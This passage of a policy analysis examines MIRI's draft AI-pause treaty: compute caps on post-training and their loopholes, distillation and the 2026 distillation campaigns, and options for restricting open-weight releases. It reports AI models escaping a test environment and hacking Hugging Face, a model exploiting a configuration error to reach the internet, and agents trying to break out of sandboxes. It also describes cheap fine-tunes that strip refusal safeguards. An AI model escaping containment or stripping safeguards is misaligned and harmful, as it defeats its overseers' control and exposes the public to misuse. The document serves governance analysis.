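The clause applies to old models of every size. Oddly, the owner of a small model that took 10²¹ FLOP to pretrain could add only 10²³ FLOP in a post-training run, but could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP by starting again from random weights. This is harmless if no model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP is dangerous, which is the assumption behind the whole scheme.

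The draft is also unclear about a model halfway through pretraining when the agreement takes effect. If that model already counts as "created", its developer can use up to 10²³ more FLOP to finish it. If not, the run would presumably fall under the 10²⁴ limit, and the developer would have to stop if the run had already passed it. Negotiators would need to settle this, since companies would have a strong reason to start large runs just before the deadline.

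### What the limits would allow

Governments would have to move every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. The largest cluster that could lawfully operate elsewhere would therefore have 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues assume 990 trillion operations per second for each chip, so the cluster's speed is

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time the cluster would need. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the amount of text a model could train on. The table is for a model that uses 32 billion weights for each token.

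| Threshold | Time on 16 H100s at full speed | Time at 40 per cent of full speed | Training text for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (reporting) | 7.3 days | 18 days | 52 billion tokens |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training cap) | 73 days | 6 months | 520 billion tokens |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (general cap) | 2 years | 5 years | 5.2 trillion tokens |

MIRI's figure of 730 days for 10²⁴ FLOP assumes full speed, which real training runs do not reach. This overstates the danger of a small hidden cluster, so the assumption errs on the side of caution. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about a million dollars. At the same price per FLOP, a run at the post-training cap would cost about $100,000, which many companies and universities could afford.

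An ordinary fine-tune is much smaller. Suppose a company trains the same model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. Training on those 30 million tokens uses about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take one H100 about four hours at 40 per cent of full speed. The company could repeat this more than 1,700 times before the combined total reached even the reporting threshold.

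Early reasoning models come much closer to the cap. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Scher and colleagues' figures, so the reinforcement learning took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly above the cap. A slightly shorter run would have been lawful with the inspectors' approval.

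The cap is far more restrictive for companies that now use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A company that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each would have to make its next reinforcement learning run 500 times smaller. The draft would end reinforcement learning at frontier scale, but the owner of an existing model could still do roughly as much of it as was used to produce the first reasoning models. Another 10²³ FLOP would probably add little to a leading model that has already had far more, unless it went into a skill that earlier training had neglected.

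### Hard cases

The draft sets its limits per run, and neither its definitions nor its training article has an explicit rule for adding runs together. A company could train an old model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, just under the post-training cap of 10²³, and then train the result with the same amount again. After ten such runs, it would have used nine times the cap. Each run exceeds the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, so the inspectors would see every application and could refuse the second. They would not see runs just below that threshold. A group with 16 H100s at full speed could finish one of those a week, and its total would pass the cap in about ten and a half weeks.

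A drafter could prevent this by having the rule count all training on a model and its descendants since the agreement took effect. But a developer who downloads an open-weight model that others have already fine-tuned may not know how much of the allowance they have used. The rule would need either a public record of each model's training or a standard figure for models without one.

**Text generated during reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, the model uses about two operations per weight to write a token and about six to learn from it. If the count includes both, the cap allows the model in the table to learn from about 390 billion tokens instead of 520 billion. The difference grows when the developer discards some attempts. If the model learns from one of every four tokens it writes, the total is 14 operations per weight for each token it learns from, and the cap allows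 only about 220 billion.

The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning as a whole, so it most naturally covers the compute used to generate text. It is unclear whether that compute still counts if a company generates the text separately and stores it. The company could call the generation inference and report only the later training. Recital 111, in the explanatory preamble to the European Union's AI Act, includes synthetic data generation in a model's training compute. A post-training cap would need a similar provision, preferably in a binding article.

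**Merged models.** Developers can combine models with the same architecture by averaging their weights, which takes a negligible amount of compute (a few trillion operations for a trillion-weight model). Ten groups could train copies of an old model on different subjects, using less than 10²³ FLOP each, and then average the results. Averaging does not always preserve what each copy learned, but when it does, the merged model benefits from up to 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training.

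Merging models by simple averaging probably isn't a training run under the draft, because nothing is optimised. Searching for the best proportions for the mix probably is, though the search could still be too small to need reporting. The treaty's restrictions on research would help a little because, as MIRI's summary notes, they extend to distributed and decentralised training. A more direct remedy would be to assign a merged model the combined FLOP of all the models that went into it, counting any shared training only once.

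**A small harmful fine-tune.** Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model and trains it on 500 examples of answers to requests it would normally refuse. With 500 tokens per example and three passes, training the model in the table would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, around 1/70,000 of the reporting threshold. A single H100 could do this in about six minutes. If the model learned chemistry or programming in pretraining, the person does not have to teach it much of either, and the new examples only have to change when it uses what it knows.

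Better accounting cannot solve this case, unlike the other three. A limit low enough to cover the harmful fine-tune would also cover almost every student project and business application, and no agency could inspect them all. MIRI chose 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. Its cap can limit how much capability people add to existing models, but it does very little to stop them from removing safeguards on abilities the models already have.

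### How existing laws count further training

Laws in the European Union and the United States already count training compute, but to decide who has legal duties rather than to forbid training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects this to be rare.

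For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times MIRI's post-training cap. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it is more than 300 times the cap. Because the threshold rises with the original model's training compute, the strongest models can be modified the most. That is reasonable for deciding whether the modifier or the original company did most of the work and should answer for the result. But it would be a poor rule for a pause, because further training is most worrying on the strongest models.

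The EU rule also treats the original provider differently. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further development by that provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model, however much compute it uses, so the provider keeps its existing duties. A pause that borrowed this rule and restricted only "new models" would let OpenAI or Google continue reinforcement learning on their own models without limit.

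A modifier often cannot know how much compute the original model took to train. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines therefore provide default figures of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models in the EU's "systemic risk" category and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A treaty that added up training compute across several owners could use similar defaults for models with no records.

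A draft of the EU guidelines proposed a much lower fixed threshold for modifications, about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That is slightly below the level at which MIRI would require a report. The final text from the European Commission (2025) has an annex on estimating training compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture, the same two methods used in the calculations above. The 2025 text may no longer be the latest. Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules with the date 18 July 2026, which could be a revision or a slip for 2025.

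California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI frontier governance framework compliance era*. These duties include publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The compute total includes fine-tuning as well as the original training, as a commenter under MIRI's post pointed out. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by stopping pretraining early and doing the rest as post-training.

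New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required a compute cost above $100 million, and it had a separate test for models distilled from such a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that it be amended to more closely match California's law, so the June definitions don't reliably show how New York now counts further training.

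| Rule | What counts | Line | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Each post-training run | 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| EU guidelines (2025) | Modification by another company | A third of the original model's compute | Duties of a provider |
| California SB 53 | Original training and later fine-tuning | 10²⁶ FLOP in total | Safety framework and other duties |
| New York RAISE Act (June 2025 bill) | Training of the model | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute | Safety duties |

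California's cumulative compute total is the best basis for a post-training cap, but the count should start on the day a pause begins. Many frontier models have already used so much compute that a count from the beginning of pretraining would forbid even a six-minute fine-tune. Starting later would keep small projects legal and still add successive runs together.

### OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning

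In August 2026, OpenAI reported a pause on post-training that did not use a FLOP limit. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. Its internal policy required a pause in development at that level, and Forlini described the pause as the first time the company had stopped any AI development over safety.

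OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. During the halt, staff strengthened security and extended monitoring of the research systems. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Forlini reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

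OpenAI based its restrictions on the model and the type of work. For models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol, it required the new monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. Its strictest security rules applied to work with Astra and with cyber models. These criteria address the danger OpenAI had just encountered more directly than a FLOP limit would, because a short run with internet access can do more immediate harm than a long one in isolation. The monitoring also increased the compute needed for later training, by about 20 per cent of the inference it covered.

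The episode is limited evidence about a mandatory pause. It shows that a leading developer can briefly stop its main form of post-training without stopping the rest of its research. But OpenAI chose the boundaries and end date itself, and its announcement included neither a start date nor the amount of training postponed, so outsiders could not calculate how much capability the pause delayed. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing across companies and countries.

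A further pause followed within weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, without internet access. In both cases the company was trying to make training safe enough to continue, so such pauses are of little help in deciding how to cap the training itself.

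### Whether compute is the right thing to count

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds like those governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk. The relationship is loose partly because fine-tuning can improve a model with little compute, as it did with Toolformer.

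MIRI accepts much of this. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure these only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model, whereas a FLOP limit applies before training. MIRI also concedes that it doesn't know how many FLOP would produce superintelligence. The usual scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, and only for fixed algorithms and data. Nobody has a reliable way to use that prediction to tell whether a model will be able to do something like AI research.

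MIRI sees this uncertainty as a reason to set the limit low. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. The draft's research restrictions and adjustable thresholds are meant to keep the limit effective as algorithms improve. One commenter under the post thought superintelligence might take as little as 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. If so, the necessary threshold would be impractical to enforce, and a plan based on FLOP limits would not work.

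MIRI's reply is more convincing for pretraining than for post-training. A new model begins with no abilities, and its developer cannot test the finished version in advance. Post-training starts with a model whose abilities are known, and inspectors can test it again at each checkpoint instead of predicting its abilities from FLOP alone. FLOP is also a worse guide in post-training because its effect depends so much on the choice of examples, the method and how much similar training the model has already had. One run of 10²³ FLOP could make a model translate slightly more fluently, while another run of the same size could make the same model much better at hacking.

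MIRI recommends keeping new capabilities below the current frontier as a precaution. Its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on new models serves that aim, but its post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP lets developers improve existing frontier models. Any permitted improvement to the best of them would advance the frontier, and without a rule for adding runs together, developers could make several in succession.

A stronger version of the rule would keep the limit of 10²³ FLOP on each existing model's total post-training compute but rely more on testing models before they reach it. The draft already gives the agency the powers this would require, to request checkpoints and halt a run, but it leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that does not yet exist. Testers would still miss abilities they failed to elicit, and they would not see runs below 10²² FLOP.

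## Distillation, or training on another model's outputs

Distillation can add a lot of capability in a training run below 10²² FLOP, MIRI's reporting threshold, because most of the computation behind the teacher model's answers happened earlier, during that model's training.

### Matching probabilities and copying answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their version, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output. Suppose the teacher is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent. Ordinary training text would give the student only the correct answer, Canberra. From the teacher's probabilities, the student can also learn that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

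Very small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues raised them with a setting called the temperature, T. If a model gives token i the raw score z_i, the token's probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 these are the model's normal probabilities. At T = 2 the three figures in the example become about 69, 21 and 10 per cent. With p for the teacher's softened probabilities and q for the student's, training usually tries to reduce the loss

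L = (1 − α) × (−log q_y) + α × T² × Σ_i p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

The term −log q_y is the ordinary pretraining loss, where q_y is the student's probability for the correct token at T = 1. The sum is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The number α sets the balance between the loss and the sum, and T² stops the teacher's influence from fading at high temperatures.

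Developers of language models often use a simpler form, in which the teacher writes an answer to a prompt x and the student learns to predict that answer token by token:

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

This is the normal fine-tuning loss, with a model as the author of the answer y.

Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities normally requires the teacher's weights, because the student needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every step. Some companies show customers the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. Anyone can compute the full set for an open-weight teacher. Training on the teacher's written answers doesn't require its weights, so a developer can pay for access to the teacher or buy answers that someone else has saved.

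A teacher model can also provide scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria so that the scores could guide the training of DeepSeek's own model. Such grading could extend reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can check the answers.

Written reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it contains the steps that led to an answer, so closed-model companies usually show customers only a summary. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained copies of one student model on either a teacher's exact reasoning or summaries of it. The students trained on the exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security work. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective, but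 a student can still learn something from the summaries and final answers.

### How close students come to their teachers

DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration of distillation in January 2025, in the paper that introduced its R1 reasoning model. It collected about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems and the rest tasks such as writing and factual questions. It then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on these samples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that had not been trained on the samples.

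| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
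| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

On each test, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored within about ten points of its teacher, which was 20 times its size. It also beat the model trained directly with reinforcement learning, by 26 points in mathematics.

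Students fall further behind their teachers when a task depends on stored knowledge. In May 2025 DeepSeek distilled a newer version of R1 into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The student scored 86.0 per cent on AIME 2024, against the teacher's 91.4, but only 61.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, against 81.0. A small model can probably store the teacher's problem-solving methods but not all of its knowledge. Narrow training data also limits students, as Cheng and colleagues found with the Gemma model they trained only on mathematics solutions.

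A student model can outperform its teacher in some areas. Microsoft's phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion weights, and about 40 per cent of its training text was synthetic. It scored 56.1 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 50.6 for GPT-4o, which Microsoft named as its teacher. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0 per cent against 39.4. One way a developer can help a student outperform its teacher is to filter the teacher's answers. If the teacher solves a problem in one attempt out of four and a program discards the failures, the student trains only on correct solutions. The developer can also combine several teachers or add reinforcement learning afterwards.

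A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. The OpenThoughts project found in 2025 that student models learned more from QwQ-32B, a small open-weight reasoning model, than from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. A pause that protected only the outputs of frontier models would therefore leave useful teachers available.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either. The likely reason is that better general reasoning helps with most tasks. Anthropic did not publish the experiment in detail, so the size of the effect remains uncertain, but the result is a reason to doubt that filtering dangerous topics out of a teacher's answers would be enough to prevent this.

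### Why a compute cap misses distillation

A run like DeepSeek's shows how little of the relevant computation a cap would count. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 32-billion-weight model on 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, and goes through them twice. That is 8 billion tokens of training, so

C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about a seventh of MIRI's reporting threshold and a sixty-fifth of its post-training cap. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would finish the run in under three days. At MIRI's figure of about a million dollars per 10²⁴ FLOP, it would cost $1,500.

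If the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, its training took around 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2,000 times as much. Writing the answers took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP more, but a training cap would normally ignore that because it was inference. The student's own pretraining doesn't count either, because it happened before the pause. The American think tank CNAS (2026) describes a cycle in which each stage of post-training prepares a model to learn from harder problems in the next. A distiller can skip much of that process by copying the results.

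Counting all of the teacher's FLOP toward the student's total would put the student in the example over even MIRI's general cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would do the same to a student trained on only ten of the teacher's answers. There is no obvious fraction to count instead, because the value of an answer depends on the student and on the other training data.

The cap does limit some forms of distillation. According to a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can get and partly on the compute available for training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, found that when a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining only up to a certain amount of student compute, which rises with the size of the student. A low cap would keep developers in the range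 where distillation has the advantage, making existing frontier models more valuable as teachers. Phi-4's training took roughly 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which MIRI's general cap would have allowed with the inspectors' approval.

In the example, buying the answers would probably cost more than the training. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $80,000, more than 50 times the price of the run. A regulator is more likely to notice that purchase than a three-day run on 16 chips.

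### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers that spread requests across many accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

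Anthropic's September report described larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
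| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 per account. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company. All the campaigns Anthropic found targeted generally available models, and it saw no attempts against its restricted Mythos models.

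Other American companies reported similar activity. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a core part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no hard evidence. By November OpenAI was banning thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

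The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They alleged that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year. They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

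None of the six firms answered questions from The Next Web or other reporters, and the three that Anthropic accused in February had also stayed silent when TechInformed covered the story. The Chinese government has replied on their behalf. An embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

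Anthropic counted the exchanges on its own servers, so the totals are probably sound. But outsiders cannot check its attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Independent evidence also suggests that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found researchers openly describing it. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model.

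It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap with US models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counts of exchanges can't resolve this, because they don't show how much a student model learned from the exchanges or how good it would have been without them.

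### US measures so far

Distillation is legal in the United States, and the federal government has responded mostly with warnings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

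Officials have discussed putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that officials had not done so by mid-October and that the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation.

Several bills before Congress address distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged lawmakers to adopt the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which had not yet passed, along with Entity List sanctions. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill from October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) noted in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal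 guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers.

Two other proposals concern government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would impose the same ban on the Department of Defense, and it covers models "substantially derived" from the restricted ones through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. That definition could be useful in a pause, although the clause restricts only what the department may use.

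### Rules a pause could adopt

**Limits on access.** A treaty could require the owners of frontier models to verify customers' identities, limit bulk use and hide their models' detailed reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some of this. Anthropic reported in its October update that new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI reported that simulated attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

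Those are large reductions, but the campaigns were also very large. A 99 per cent cut in Alibaba's total would leave about 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used in January 2025. The comparison is rough because many exchanges are single steps in a longer coding task. Buyers of saved transcripts would also never appear among the company's customers. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as elusive.

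Defences against distillation also harm ordinary users. O'Shei objects that customers need the reasoning they pay for, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. The September advisory suggested subtly degrading answers for suspected distillers without telling them, so a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and no explanation. *The Distillation Game*, by Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), treats the problem as a contest in which the teacher must stay useful while the student adapts to its defences. The outputs that make a model useful can also make it easier to imitate, so no setting removes the conflict entirely, and access limits do nothing when the teacher's weights are open.

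**Checks on the origin of training data.** Developers could keep records of where their training text came from, and inspectors could reject a run that used a prohibited teacher model. To cover the example above, MIRI's draft would need a lower threshold for reporting training data, or a separate duty. Even honest developers would find some cases difficult, because the web contains much unlabelled AI text and a vendor may not know or reveal which model wrote the examples it sells.

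A ban could apply only above a set scale, measured by the number of tokens taken from a teacher or the cost of training the student. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied its safety duties to models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, which is over 3,000 times the cost of the example run. A limit on tokens from the teacher would be better because it would measure what the student receives. Enforcing it would require adding up purchases across accounts and resellers, and small sets of well-chosen answers could still fall below the limit.

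**Contract terms.** According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. These terms are easy to adopt, and a company can close the account of a customer who breaks them. Suing a foreign company that used a false identity is much harder, and someone who buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. A company could also sell permission to distil its best model, which might suit its business but would defeat the purpose of a pause.

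A pause would probably work best if it combined access limits on the strongest closed models with a capability test for student models. The access limits would slow the transfer of capability, and the test would remove the need to trace every sentence of training data. The test would also let developers make small, cheap models that are no more dangerous than those already in use.

### Amodei and the industry letter

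In July 2026 American AI companies disagreed publicly about how to treat distillation, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. On 24 July Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", opposing restrictions on open models. The letter also defended distillation, which surprised Willison. It called distillation "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation" and placed it in a long tradition of building on existing technology. It asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with misappropriation.

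Amodei replied three days later, in a statement published by Anthropic, with a call to "crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". The main argument is that American export controls limit the computing power available in China, but distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so Chinese companies can build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Amodei thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the United States, but not level with it. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian state will overtake the United States, and considers it far less relevant whether the resulting models have open weights.

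The DeepSeek results support Amodei's claim about savings in compute. The estimate of a few months is harder to test, for the same reason that nobody can say how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation. The letter is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and a broad ban would affect many developers who have deceived nobody. But distillation, like fine-tuning, can be ordinary and still be a way around a pause.

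The two sides agree on more than they appeared to during their public quarrel. Anthropic has repeatedly called distillation a legitimate training method and uses it to make cheaper versions of its own models. In his statement, Amodei endorsed the letter's proposal to handle concerns through targeted legal and commercial frameworks. OpenAI signed the letter, and in November it asked Congress for legislation against distillation by rivals. Both sides would punish fraud and leave authorised distillation alone. They differ mainly over how serious unauthorised distillation is and how urgently the government should act.

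That shared position would leave a large gap in a pause. The newsletter Turing Post says most distillation in 2026 happens within individual laboratories, which train new models on text from their own earlier ones. This defrauds no one and has the owner's permission. But if the new model can do more than the old one, the company has advanced the frontier just as it would have through any other training.

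## What a halt on new open-weight releases could mean

Publishing a model's weights gives all of its abilities to anyone with the hardware to run it, while distillation copies some of them into another model. Neither the developer nor a government can take back copies of published weights.

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the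 order would have had little effect, because other people would have had their own copies.

A company that hosts its model can also watch for misuse and respond to it. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns of 2026 by examining requests on its own servers, and it could change its safeguards for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see the requests people send to their own copies. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one will keep it.

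The safeguards inside the weights are fragile too. Models refuse dangerous requests mostly because of post-training, which further training can undo. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that people who have the weights can remove safeguards with minimal cost and effort. It also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose, often without standard tests detecting the change. In a joint report (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu at a few thousand dollars in compute. Many criminal groups could afford ten times that amount.

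Supporters of open weights accept much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to trace or undo. The disagreement is over what rule, if any, should follow.

### Five possible rules

The rules below run from the strictest for developers to the mildest.

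| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all releases | Every developer in the countries that adopt it | Publishing any new weights | Hosted access to models; use of weights already published |
| Ban above a capability line | Developers of strong models | A test result above the line | Publishing weaker models; hosted access to strong ones |
| Fixed delay | Any developer who wants to publish weights | The date the model was finished or first offered to customers | Hosted access at once; publication after the delay |
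| Testing before release | Developers of sufficiently capable models | A plan to release | Publication after the test, or only after a pass if the testers can block it |
| Ban on domestic use of foreign models | Companies and agencies that use models | The country the model came from | Publication everywhere; use abroad; use of domestic models |

None of the main pause proposals includes a ban on all releases. The closest thing to one is a reported lobbying effort. According to the trade publication PPC Land, an anonymous source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approach the Trump administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. The source did not publish such a proposal, and Anthropic denies ever having asked for a ban.

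A full ban would cover many harmless models. By July 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 that generate text. Özcan and colleagues note that some of the ten most popular were about 400 times larger than others. A drafter would also have to decide whether a fine-tuned version of an already public model counts as a new release. If it does, a student who uploads a slightly adjusted model breaks the law, but if it doesn't, a company could greatly improve a public model and publish the result as a fine-tune. One solution would be to exempt versions made with less than 10²² FLOP of further training, MIRI's reporting threshold, although harmful fine-tunes could also stay below that limit.

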